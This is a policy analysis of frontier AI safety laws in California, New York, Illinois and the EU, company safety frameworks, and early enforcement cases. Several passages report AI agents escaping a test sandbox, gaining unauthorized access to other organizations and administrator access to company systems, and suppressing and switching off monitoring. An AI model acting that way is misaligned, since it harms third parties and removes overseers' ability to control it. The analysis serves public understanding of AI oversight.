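For now, developers decide whether to disclose most near misses. OpenAI published its account of the attack, and Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations. In July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had revealed nothing similar, which didn't mean that nothing had happened. After California sued OpenAI, a spokesperson complained that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whatever the merits of the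 lawsuit, another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude from it that a company with no duty to report a similar near miss would do better to stay silent.

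## How developers responded

The same few companies took part in the debates over all three sets of rules. CSIS lists Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among those that gave their views to legislators and regulators. It finds that the industry generally preferred flexible rules that each company could adapt to its own products. The companies disagreed about which of the resulting rules they could accept.

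### Support and opposition in the states

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) would have preferred a federal law but argued that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. The bill was also close to a law the company had proposed earlier that year, which would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and issue a system card with each release, forbidden them to lie about compliance, and protected whistleblowers. SB 53 includes a version of each provision and also requires developers to report incidents and describe how they protect their model weights. But by the time of the endorsement, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was analyzing a version of the bill, amended on 5 September, that no longer required annual audits. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence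 of whether Anthropic would have backed the stronger version.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, joined a coalition letter against SB 53 and asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) argues that developers can't foresee or control what other people do with their models, and that New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases gave no criteria for an adequate safeguard. It predicts that lawsuits over other people's misuse would force many open-model projects to close or leave the state. It also opposes mandatory audits, arguing that they would add rigid costs without improving safety.

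The trade group CCIA got part of what it wanted. New York's final act has no release ban, and neither state requires audits. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and both states make developers explain their redactions, which CCIA considered worse than letting them withhold confidential information outright.

CCIA also complained that both bills focused on large developers, although small ones can build equally risky models. That is a fair point, and acting on it would have meant extending the duties to more companies, as a uniform floor requires. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold instead.

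It is hard to prove that lobbying caused any particular cut, but the evidence in California is fairly strong. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them, and committee staff listed the cuts that addressed opponents' concerns. In New York, the audit requirement met "fierce opposition" before it was dropped, according to CSIS. The governor also wanted a law that matched California's, which would explain much of the later rewriting even without lobbying. CSIS notes that one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, the power to shut a model down completely, has not returned in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

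OpenAI changed its position most visibly. The Next Web describes SB 53 as a law OpenAI once fought, but in June 2026 the company offered it as a national model. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework based on the "emerging consensus" in state safety laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the plan would codify SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If Congress copied the Illinois law in full, it would require the audits that California and New York dropped.

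### Who signed the EU Code

By the end of July 2025, Google and OpenAI had agreed to the Code of Practice, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta refused, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

Meta's objection has some merit on outside evaluation, which the Code provides for but Article 55 doesn't mention. CSIS reports that the industry generally raised this objection during the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework". Other large developers signed the Code despite the industry's objection.

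Meta must still comply with Article 55, but by its own method. Rivals can't tell in advance how much work that method will involve, because Meta hasn't committed to the Code's risk tiers or safety margins.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The omission makes little difference to a safety floor, because the other two chapters concern documentation and copyright.

The European Commission said in 2026 that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it. Meta's refusal to sign is therefore an exception, though an important one because there are so few leading developers.

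### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI must keep under the EU Code. The company also maintains its older Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary and, according to OpenAI (2026), includes practices that go beyond the law.

The Governance Framework applies to models that meet the legal definitions in California and the EU, which depend partly on training compute. The Preparedness Framework has no compute threshold and may define catastrophic risk differently.

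The Governance Framework defines its three risk tiers by what a model can do. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine, or gives minor help to experts. A Tier 2 model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with what they could have done with 2021 tools. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological one without human intervention, given the right equipment.

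The document has similar tiers for cyberattack and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, its fourth category. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. The published text is only a summary, so the fuller version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain the manipulation tiers that the EU Code requires.

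Some of the commitments are firm. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model with an unacceptable level of remaining risk unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. In the past, it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when tests could not rule that out. However, the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold rests on a "holistic judgment", and OpenAI says only that it "may" ask outside experts for help.

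OpenAI's framework treats internal use narrowly. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal models, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to address risks from internal use and names that risk as one example. The framework's stated scope appears to leave out other risks, such as an employee using an unreleased model to plan a biological attack.

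SB 53's duty to follow a published framework applies to OpenAI's Governance Framework. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in its separate Preparedness Framework, the state would probably have to show that the company had made a false statement about its safety practices. A company can therefore put its more ambitious promises in a document where breaking them carries less legal risk.

This arrangement has a benefit, because cautious lawyers would remove many aspirations if every one became a legal duty. But customers who read both documents may not realize that they have different legal force.

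### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, remains voluntary. According to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wants to keep that policy focused on its most central measures and will address differing legal requirements in separate documents.

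Google keeps its framework in one document. A member of GovAI, a research organization, welcomed this in a review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, arguing that the other two companies hadn't needed to separate their frameworks. The reviewer also praised Google's new "tracked" capability levels, which require a response to significant risks before they become severe, but found little outside accountability, because the framework doesn't say who can block a release or when outside experts take part.

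Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets different rules for internal use depending on the danger. If someone could misuse a model to help build a weapon, Google requires deployment safeguards only for external release, although security measures still protect the model's weights. If a model could greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control, Google also requires deployment safeguards for "high-risk" internal deployment.

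xAI's framework has changed the most in character. In August 2025, before California had passed SB 53, xAI (2025) already had a framework covering malicious use and loss of control, with numerical thresholds. The December version states that it complies with SB 53. In it, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model: it had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's normal answers with those it gives under pressure to lie.

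These limits were easy to check but lenient. A model that lied 49% of the time on MASK would have passed. The limit on restricted questions measured how often the model answered, while the thresholds at OpenAI and Google measure what a model can do. A model that could teach a novice to make a pathogen but answered only 3% of restricted questions would have met xAI's limit. At OpenAI it would be in Tier 2, and the company would have to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. If each rephrased request had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a 78% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and xAI also used filters to block such answers, but the example shows why a low answer rate is weak evidence of safety.

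In June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced this framework with one that closely follows the EU Code. The new framework covers the Code's four compulsory risks and commits xAI to estimating the probability and severity of each, but its rules for accepting a risk contain neither of the old numerical limits. In the December text, xAI also said that it worked with government bodies, private testing firms and academics to identify the steps at which to stop a would-be attacker. The corresponding sentence in June mentions no outside partners. The new framework is broader, but a prosecutor would find it harder to show that xAI had broken it.

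| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current document | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025, since revised | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Frontier AI Framework, June 2026 |
| One document for all purposes | No; separate voluntary framework | No; separate voluntary policy | Apparently yes | Apparently yes |
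| Risks | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Cyberattack; CBRN weapons; sabotage by AI and loss of control | Cyberattack; CBRN weapons; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Cyberattack; CBRN weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
| Thresholds | Three tiers for every risk except manipulation | Tiers of model capability | "Critical" levels for severe harm; lower "tracked" levels for some risks | Risk tiers; no numerical limits in the rules for accepting risk |
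| Outside testing | "May" seek outside input | Voluntary policy promises outside review of some risk reports | Outside experts "as needed" | Not required by the rules for accepting risk |
| Internal use | "In some cases", for models that get around oversight | No details in the company's public summary | Safeguards for high-risk internal use, but not against misuse | Rules for accepting risk also apply to development and use |

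The entries for Anthropic rely mostly on the company's own December 2025 summary of its framework. The entry on outside review comes from the GovAI member's article.

Meta also rewrote its framework in 2026, although it had refused to sign the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the new text explains in more detail how Meta identifies risks and models threats, and has provisions on loss of control. The index still recommends that Meta make its thresholds measurable and set up a way to audit its compliance.

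### Independent scores

The most detailed study of the frameworks appeared just before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

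These scores measure what companies promised in writing. A detailed framework would score well even if the company ignored it, and good practices would not make up for a short one. It is also debatable whether a young industry should have to meet standards that aviation developed over decades.

That objection doesn't apply to a second figure in the study. Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any of the twelve companies had achieved on each criterion, and found that a company matching all of them would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. Anthropic, for example, described in detail a role much like that of an executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero on that criterion. A law could therefore have set a floor well above what most companies promised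 by requiring only what at least one company had already promised.

The AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and a wider range of conduct. Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The table below gives each company's grade for safety frameworks and its overall grades in this edition and the previous one, from winter 2025.

| Company | Safety framework, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 |
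|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved overall, while four did worse. This is weak evidence about the laws because the overall grade covers matters they don't address. The Future of Life Institute also added indicators on military use and on companies' responses to major safety incidents, and the experts graded xAI before its June framework appeared. But if the laws had greatly improved safety practices in their first five months, one might have expected more companies to improve.

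The index lists no published framework for the three Chinese companies or the French company Mistral. It contrasts the EU's leading role in regulation with the last-place ranking of Europe's top AI company. The lack of a published framework doesn't prove that Mistral has broken EU law, since it could have given the AI Office a document that the experts never saw.

### How the frameworks changed in 2026

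*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of frameworks, whereas scores of this kind describe a framework on one date. The study traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and classified each as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document or new. It counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, or what result triggered it.

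Six of the twelve revisions produced versions dated 2026, after SB 53 took effect.

| Company | Added | Strengthened | Weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 4 | 56 |
| Google DeepMind | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Meta | 57 | 13 | 11 |
| Microsoft | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Naver | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| xAI | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 121 | 45 | 117 |

Zhu's main finding is that about three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments, across all twelve revisions, weakened, removed or moved them. That figure excludes new commitments, which made up 43% of all material changes in the six 2026 revisions, compared with 26% in the earlier six. In the 2026 revisions, the companies added slightly more commitments than they weakened, removed or moved.

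Much of the increase comes from Meta's revision, without which the 2026 figure falls to 32%. The count for Naver is uncertain because its earlier version is public only as an English summary, which makes some old commitments look new.

A simple count of changes can't show whether the frameworks became stricter overall, because a new promise to keep a glossary would count as much as the loss of a promise to stop training. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached their limits, and that some now make a pause depend on competitors. Those pledges are among the most important a framework can contain.

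Anthropic's revision also shows that moving a commitment doesn't always weaken it. Zhu found that the company had transferred its commitments on security audits from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework. The move made them harder for readers to find but probably easier for California to enforce. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* cautiously defends the revision as a whole, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also warns that other developers may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

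Companies often failed to explain what they had changed. Eight revisions came with some explanation, but for 64% of their material changes, the explanation alone did not show what had changed and in which direction. For about half of those changes, it named the right commitment or the general kind of commitment. Companies did not mention the rest, which made up 30% of all material changes. They failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment, and 52% of those that strengthened one.

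SB 53's requirement to justify material modifications doesn't seem to have helped so far. Readers couldn't identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few cases. xAI published no explanation for its June revision.

A serious limitation of the study is that language models from Anthropic, one of the companies studied, did the initial coding and the reliability checks. The author made the final decisions, and no other person coded the texts independently. The models disagreed with the author fairly often about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed with the author much better on which changes were material and on their direction, so the counts in the table are more reliable than the 64% figure.

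### Old habits and new duties

Most of what the laws require was already normal at the leading companies. METR dates the first voluntary safety frameworks to September 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that all predate Governor Newsom's signing of SB 53. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published a week before the signing, already included plans to identify dangerous capability levels and prepare safeguards for them. Several companies also published system cards and paid for outside tests. Anthropic described SB 53 as formalizing practices that responsible developers already followed voluntarily.

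The laws most clearly affected which risks the developers' documents cover. xAI's June framework cites the EU Code as the source of its four risk domains, two more than xAI listed in December. Loss of control is also new in OpenAI's Governance Framework, if the Midas Project is right about OpenAI's older framework. OpenAI now decides every six months whether to update its risk reports on its most capable models in the EU, and promises to publish justifications for material changes to the framework within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their compliance documents only because of the laws.

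The cause of other changes is less certain. Google introduced its tracked capability levels and Meta expanded its framework while the new duties were taking effect, but models were also becoming much more capable. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A company might well have revised its framework after that even without a new law. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also expanded its testing in 2026, but under voluntary agreements with the companies.

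Five of the twelve companies with frameworks (Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic and G42) hadn't published a second numbered or dated version by the time of Zhu's study. Some of them may never have trained a model large enough for the laws to cover.

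## Penalties, supervision and the first cases

How closely a developer follows its framework depends partly on the penalty for a breach and on who would notice it. California's Attorney General can ask a court to fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. From January, New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The European Commission can impose fines itself, up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also act against the model, as WSGR Data Advisor explains.

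| Power | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who imposes it | A court, at the Attorney General's request | For most violations, a court, at the Attorney General's request | The Commission |
| Getting information | Reports that SB 53 requires; the Attorney General's general subpoena power | Same, plus any further reports the new office requires by rule | Requests for information and documents; access to models for testing |
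| Control over a model | None in SB 53 | Large developers may not operate in the state unless they register | Corrective measures; in serious cases, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Writing rules | Only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules | Office in the Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the act | Commission may adjust the compute threshold and benchmarks |

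### The maximum fines and one company's revenue

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine per violation, about every 80 seconds, and $3 million, New York's maximum, about every four minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue would be about $12 billion for Alphabet. A California court would have to impose the maximum fine for 12,000 violations to reach that sum.

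A flat maximum fine also weighs more heavily on smaller competitors. A $1 million fine is about 0.17% of revenue for a developer that earns $600 million a year, roughly 670 times the share it would be for Alphabet. A percentage cap is the same share of revenue for both. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore be fined around 4% of it in the EU, while neither state's Attorney General could seek a civil penalty from it under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

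The size of a fine may depend on whose turnover the Commission counts. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the provider of its most capable models in the EU. A company in that position could argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts. The argument would probably fail, since EU competition and data protection law usually bases fines on the whole corporate group's turnover, but a large developer could save billions of dollars if it succeeded.

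### Who does the supervising

California divides the work between two bodies, neither of which is a specialist AI regulator. Cal OES receives the incident reports and risk summaries, but it mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies, and SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer or examine a model. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas and sue, and the complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers from his department besides himself, a sizeable team for one case. Lawyers can prove on their own that a company failed to publish a document, but they would need expert witnesses to show that a company tested its model badly.

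New York put its office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Since 2017 the department has enforced a cybersecurity regulation that requires those companies to report certain incidents within 72 hours, the same period that the RAISE Act gives AI developers. The department therefore knows how to run a reporting system and examine a company's written policies, but it has had no comparable experience with frontier models. Large developers will pay for the new office, which should protect it from ordinary budget cuts. The state's Attorney General has also set up an AI unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes.

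The EU has assembled the most technical expertise. On 3 August 2026, the European Commission announced that the AI Office can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. Panel members advise the office but don't replace staff who can spend weeks going through a developer's test results. The Code's drafters had endorsed an AI safety unit of 100 people for such work.

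The AI Office also has duties beyond frontier models. When the same company provides both an AI system and the model underneath, the Office enforces the Act's bans on manipulative and other harmful systems, and its rules on labeling deepfakes and telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. It does the same for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A complaint about an unlabeled deepfake is easier to investigate than a claim that a company misjudged the risk of losing control of its model, so the easier cases may crowd out the harder ones.

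### The AI Office since 2 August 2026

When enforcement began, the AI Office opened several channels for outsiders to report violations. Anyone can file a complaint about the AI systems it supervises. People who work with model providers can report them securely through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain about that model's provider through a separate channel. None of these channels fits a laboratory that suspects a competitor of skipping its evaluations very well, though the laboratory could presumably write to the office.

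The Commission's announcement named no company under investigation. The office still prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues and keeps its formal powers for concerns that the talks don't resolve. WSGR Data Advisor expects the dialogues to continue and perhaps intensify, but considers the office's future use of its formal powers hard to predict. The European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have pressed for strong enforcement of AI rules.

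Starting with talks makes sense for a new regulator. If the office thinks a biological risk test is too weak, a developer might improve the test within weeks, whereas a contested fine could take years. Talks do less for a common floor, because other developers don't find out what the office demanded. A published decision against one company could help its rivals decide how large a safety margin to leave.

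The formal powers should still affect those conversations. A provider that withholds information, answers inaccurately or refuses access to its model risks a fine even if the model turns out to be safe. In serious cases the office can also seek to have the model restricted or withdrawn. A developer that released early to gain customers would then lose what it had gained in Europe, which may deter it more than a fine.

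These powers don't yet cover every model, because models on the EU market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The EU recently postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

### The Midas Project's first allegation

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a nonprofit called the Midas Project made the first public allegation that a company had broken the law. It accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI had promised. Nolan (2026) reports the arguments on both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

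OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that level under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI had not yet published its Governance Framework, and the Midas Project treated the commitments in the older Preparedness Framework as legally binding.

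OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the Midas Project had misread it. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI believed, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

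The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

Whatever the framework's grammar, OpenAI's explanation has a weakness: if the company couldn't measure long-range autonomy directly, a cautious reading would have applied the safeguards until it could. But SB 53 doesn't require a cautious reading, and a court might well accept a company's reasonable interpretation of a framework it wrote itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is."

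### Three releases without risk tiers

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three more times. It said the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September left out the Governance Framework's risk tiers. Forlini reports that the cards also have no sections for the framework's four risk categories. OpenAI denied any violation and described the Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

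The wording of the Governance Framework gives OpenAI more discretion than the allegation suggests. The company says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches. It does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for each category. It could not have published one for harmful manipulation, because the framework defines no tiers for that category. The framework also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

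Other passages in the framework favor the Midas Project. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did so for these three models, it has the results, and it is hard to see how it could provide "details" without telling readers what those results are. The framework also equates OpenAI's model report with the transparency report under SB 53, which the company must publish, so OpenAI can't easily argue that it put the tiers in a confidential report. It could still argue that SB 53 requires only a summary and that a summary may leave the tiers out.

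The missing tier may not matter much for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" under the older framework, meaning the model can carry out advanced attacks on its own, and the newer framework's description of Tier 3 is very similar, so a reader can match the rating to the tier. A reader can't do this for loss of control if, as the Midas Project says, the older framework doesn't assess it.

The potential fine depends on how a court would count violations. If it counted one per release, the maximum would be $3 million. If it counted each of the three categories with defined tiers separately, there would be nine violations and a maximum of $9 million. Under New York's scale, the fines for three violations could reach $7 million if the second and third qualified for the higher amount.

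No court or regulator is publicly known to have ruled on any of these allegations. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could do little more than publish its findings. In February his office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's first major case against a frontier developer arose from the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office's announcement of the lawsuit, argues that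 the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

In the complaint, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, without adequate monitoring, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of the agents' escape in the preceding weeks and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint also describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on the company's own infrastructure in which they gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press.

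No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state was singling the company out, and said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct the problem. He cited its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. The state disputes that OpenAI was transparent, and says the company thwarted the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

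### Why the state relied on older laws

The complaint's caption cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A section of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is something that harms or endangers a whole community. Cities and states have used nuisance law against makers of lead paint and opioids. SB 53 does not appear in the caption or in the opening paragraphs that set out the state's case.

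The most likely reason is that SB 53 doesn't prohibit most of what the state objects to. At a press conference, Bonta summed up his view of the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). SB 53 contains no such rule. It requires a large developer to describe its safeguards and then follow that description. It would also have been awkward for the state to claim that OpenAI should have reported the attack, since a Cal OES official had already told legislators that the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

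SB 53 might still have supported a narrower claim. OpenAI's Governance Framework states, among its security measures, that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation and normally can't reach outside networks. It also promises continuous monitoring. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI broke both promises, because agents roamed the internet for weeks. OpenAI could reply that it did isolate the models, and that having a safeguard fail is different from not having one. It could add that the sandboxing promise appears under the heading of insider threats, and that the framework covers internal models only "in some cases". The result would be hard to predict, and the state might collect only about $1 million if it won.

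The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine. In this case, according to the Associated Press, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. The Unfair Competition Law's civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication to the public as a separate violation. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, and a company with millions of users could face far more than 400.

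SB 53's absence from the caption does not mean that the state considers it useless, because prosecutors choose their claims for tactical reasons. SB 53 could still enter the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets prosecutors treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. LawAI expects California to use the same route to enforce another of its AI laws, on disclosing training data, because that law has no enforcement clause of its own. SB 53 does have one, so its absence from the caption is more significant than that law's would be.

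One advantage of the older laws as part of a floor is that they have no compute or revenue threshold. The start-up with $400 million in revenue, which can't be fined under SB 53, could face the same lawsuit as OpenAI. Other states can use similar laws without passing an AI safety act. Barmann notes that Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June for allegedly releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

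Nuisance law doesn't specify how to isolate a test environment. A developer finds out what the law requires when a judge decides a case, probably years after the test. Until then, two careful companies could reach quite different conclusions about how much to spend on containment.

### Whether a breach is likely to be found and costly

The chance of discovering a violation depends heavily on the duty involved. Anyone with the published documents can check whether a company's system card contains the promised information, and the Midas Project's complaint about Astra appeared 11 days after the model's release. A company that skipped a promised internal test and published a vague summary would be much harder to catch in California, where the state would probably need a whistleblower. Subpoenas help only if the company answers them fully, and the state says OpenAI did not. The state can ask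 a court to compel a better answer, but that takes time.

New York should detect skipped tests somewhat better than California once its office opens, because the office can require additional reports and share what it learns with the Attorney General. The EU is more likely than either state to discover a skipped test, because the AI Office receives signatories' model reports and can test models itself. How often it does so will depend on whether it has enough staff to read the reports.

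The state fines are too small to matter to the largest developers, and enforcement has been slow so far. Ten months after the first allegation against OpenAI, no penalty has become public, and the company has released several more models. Publicity may hurt a company more than the fine, especially one that sells to banks and hospitals, but only if its customers care about a missing risk tier. On the evidence so far, SB 53 doesn't meet the fourth condition of a uniform floor, and the RAISE Act, which has similar penalties, probably won't either.

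Under the EU rules, a fine of 3% of turnover would be large for any company, and a forced withdrawal from the European market could cost more. But the AI Office has had these powers for only four months, and developers will judge the risk mainly by how it handles the first serious breach. In California, the largest threat to a frontier developer is now the lawsuit against OpenAI, which the state could have brought even if SB 53 had never passed.

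## Other states, Congress and federal preemption

California and New York can enforce their laws only as long as Congress allows it. Under preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar the states from legislating on a subject altogether.

A federal minimum would apply in every state and leave stricter state laws in force, while a federal ceiling would override those laws as well. Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report a critical safety incident. If that were a minimum, it would in practice shorten California's 15-day deadline and leave New York's 72-hour deadline in place. If it were a ceiling, it would replace both deadlines, so California would learn of incidents sooner and New York later. A ceiling could be stricter than any current state law, but states could not add to it.

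States have been converging on similar rules without Congress. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS finds the same pattern in bills pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. It adds that the most burdensome state proposals have failed, while those that resemble what companies already do have become law. The states are therefore agreeing on a fairly undemanding standard, with one exception.

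### Illinois's compulsory audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls its annual independent audit a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws. The act otherwise largely follows those laws, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, the same ten framework topics and New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

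From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year. A company that becomes large later has 90 days before this duty applies, so one whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would have to comply from 1 April 2029.

The company chooses and pays the auditor, and the state doesn't license auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It prevents the most basic conflicts of interest by barring the company and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and barring fees that depend on the audit's result.

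The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

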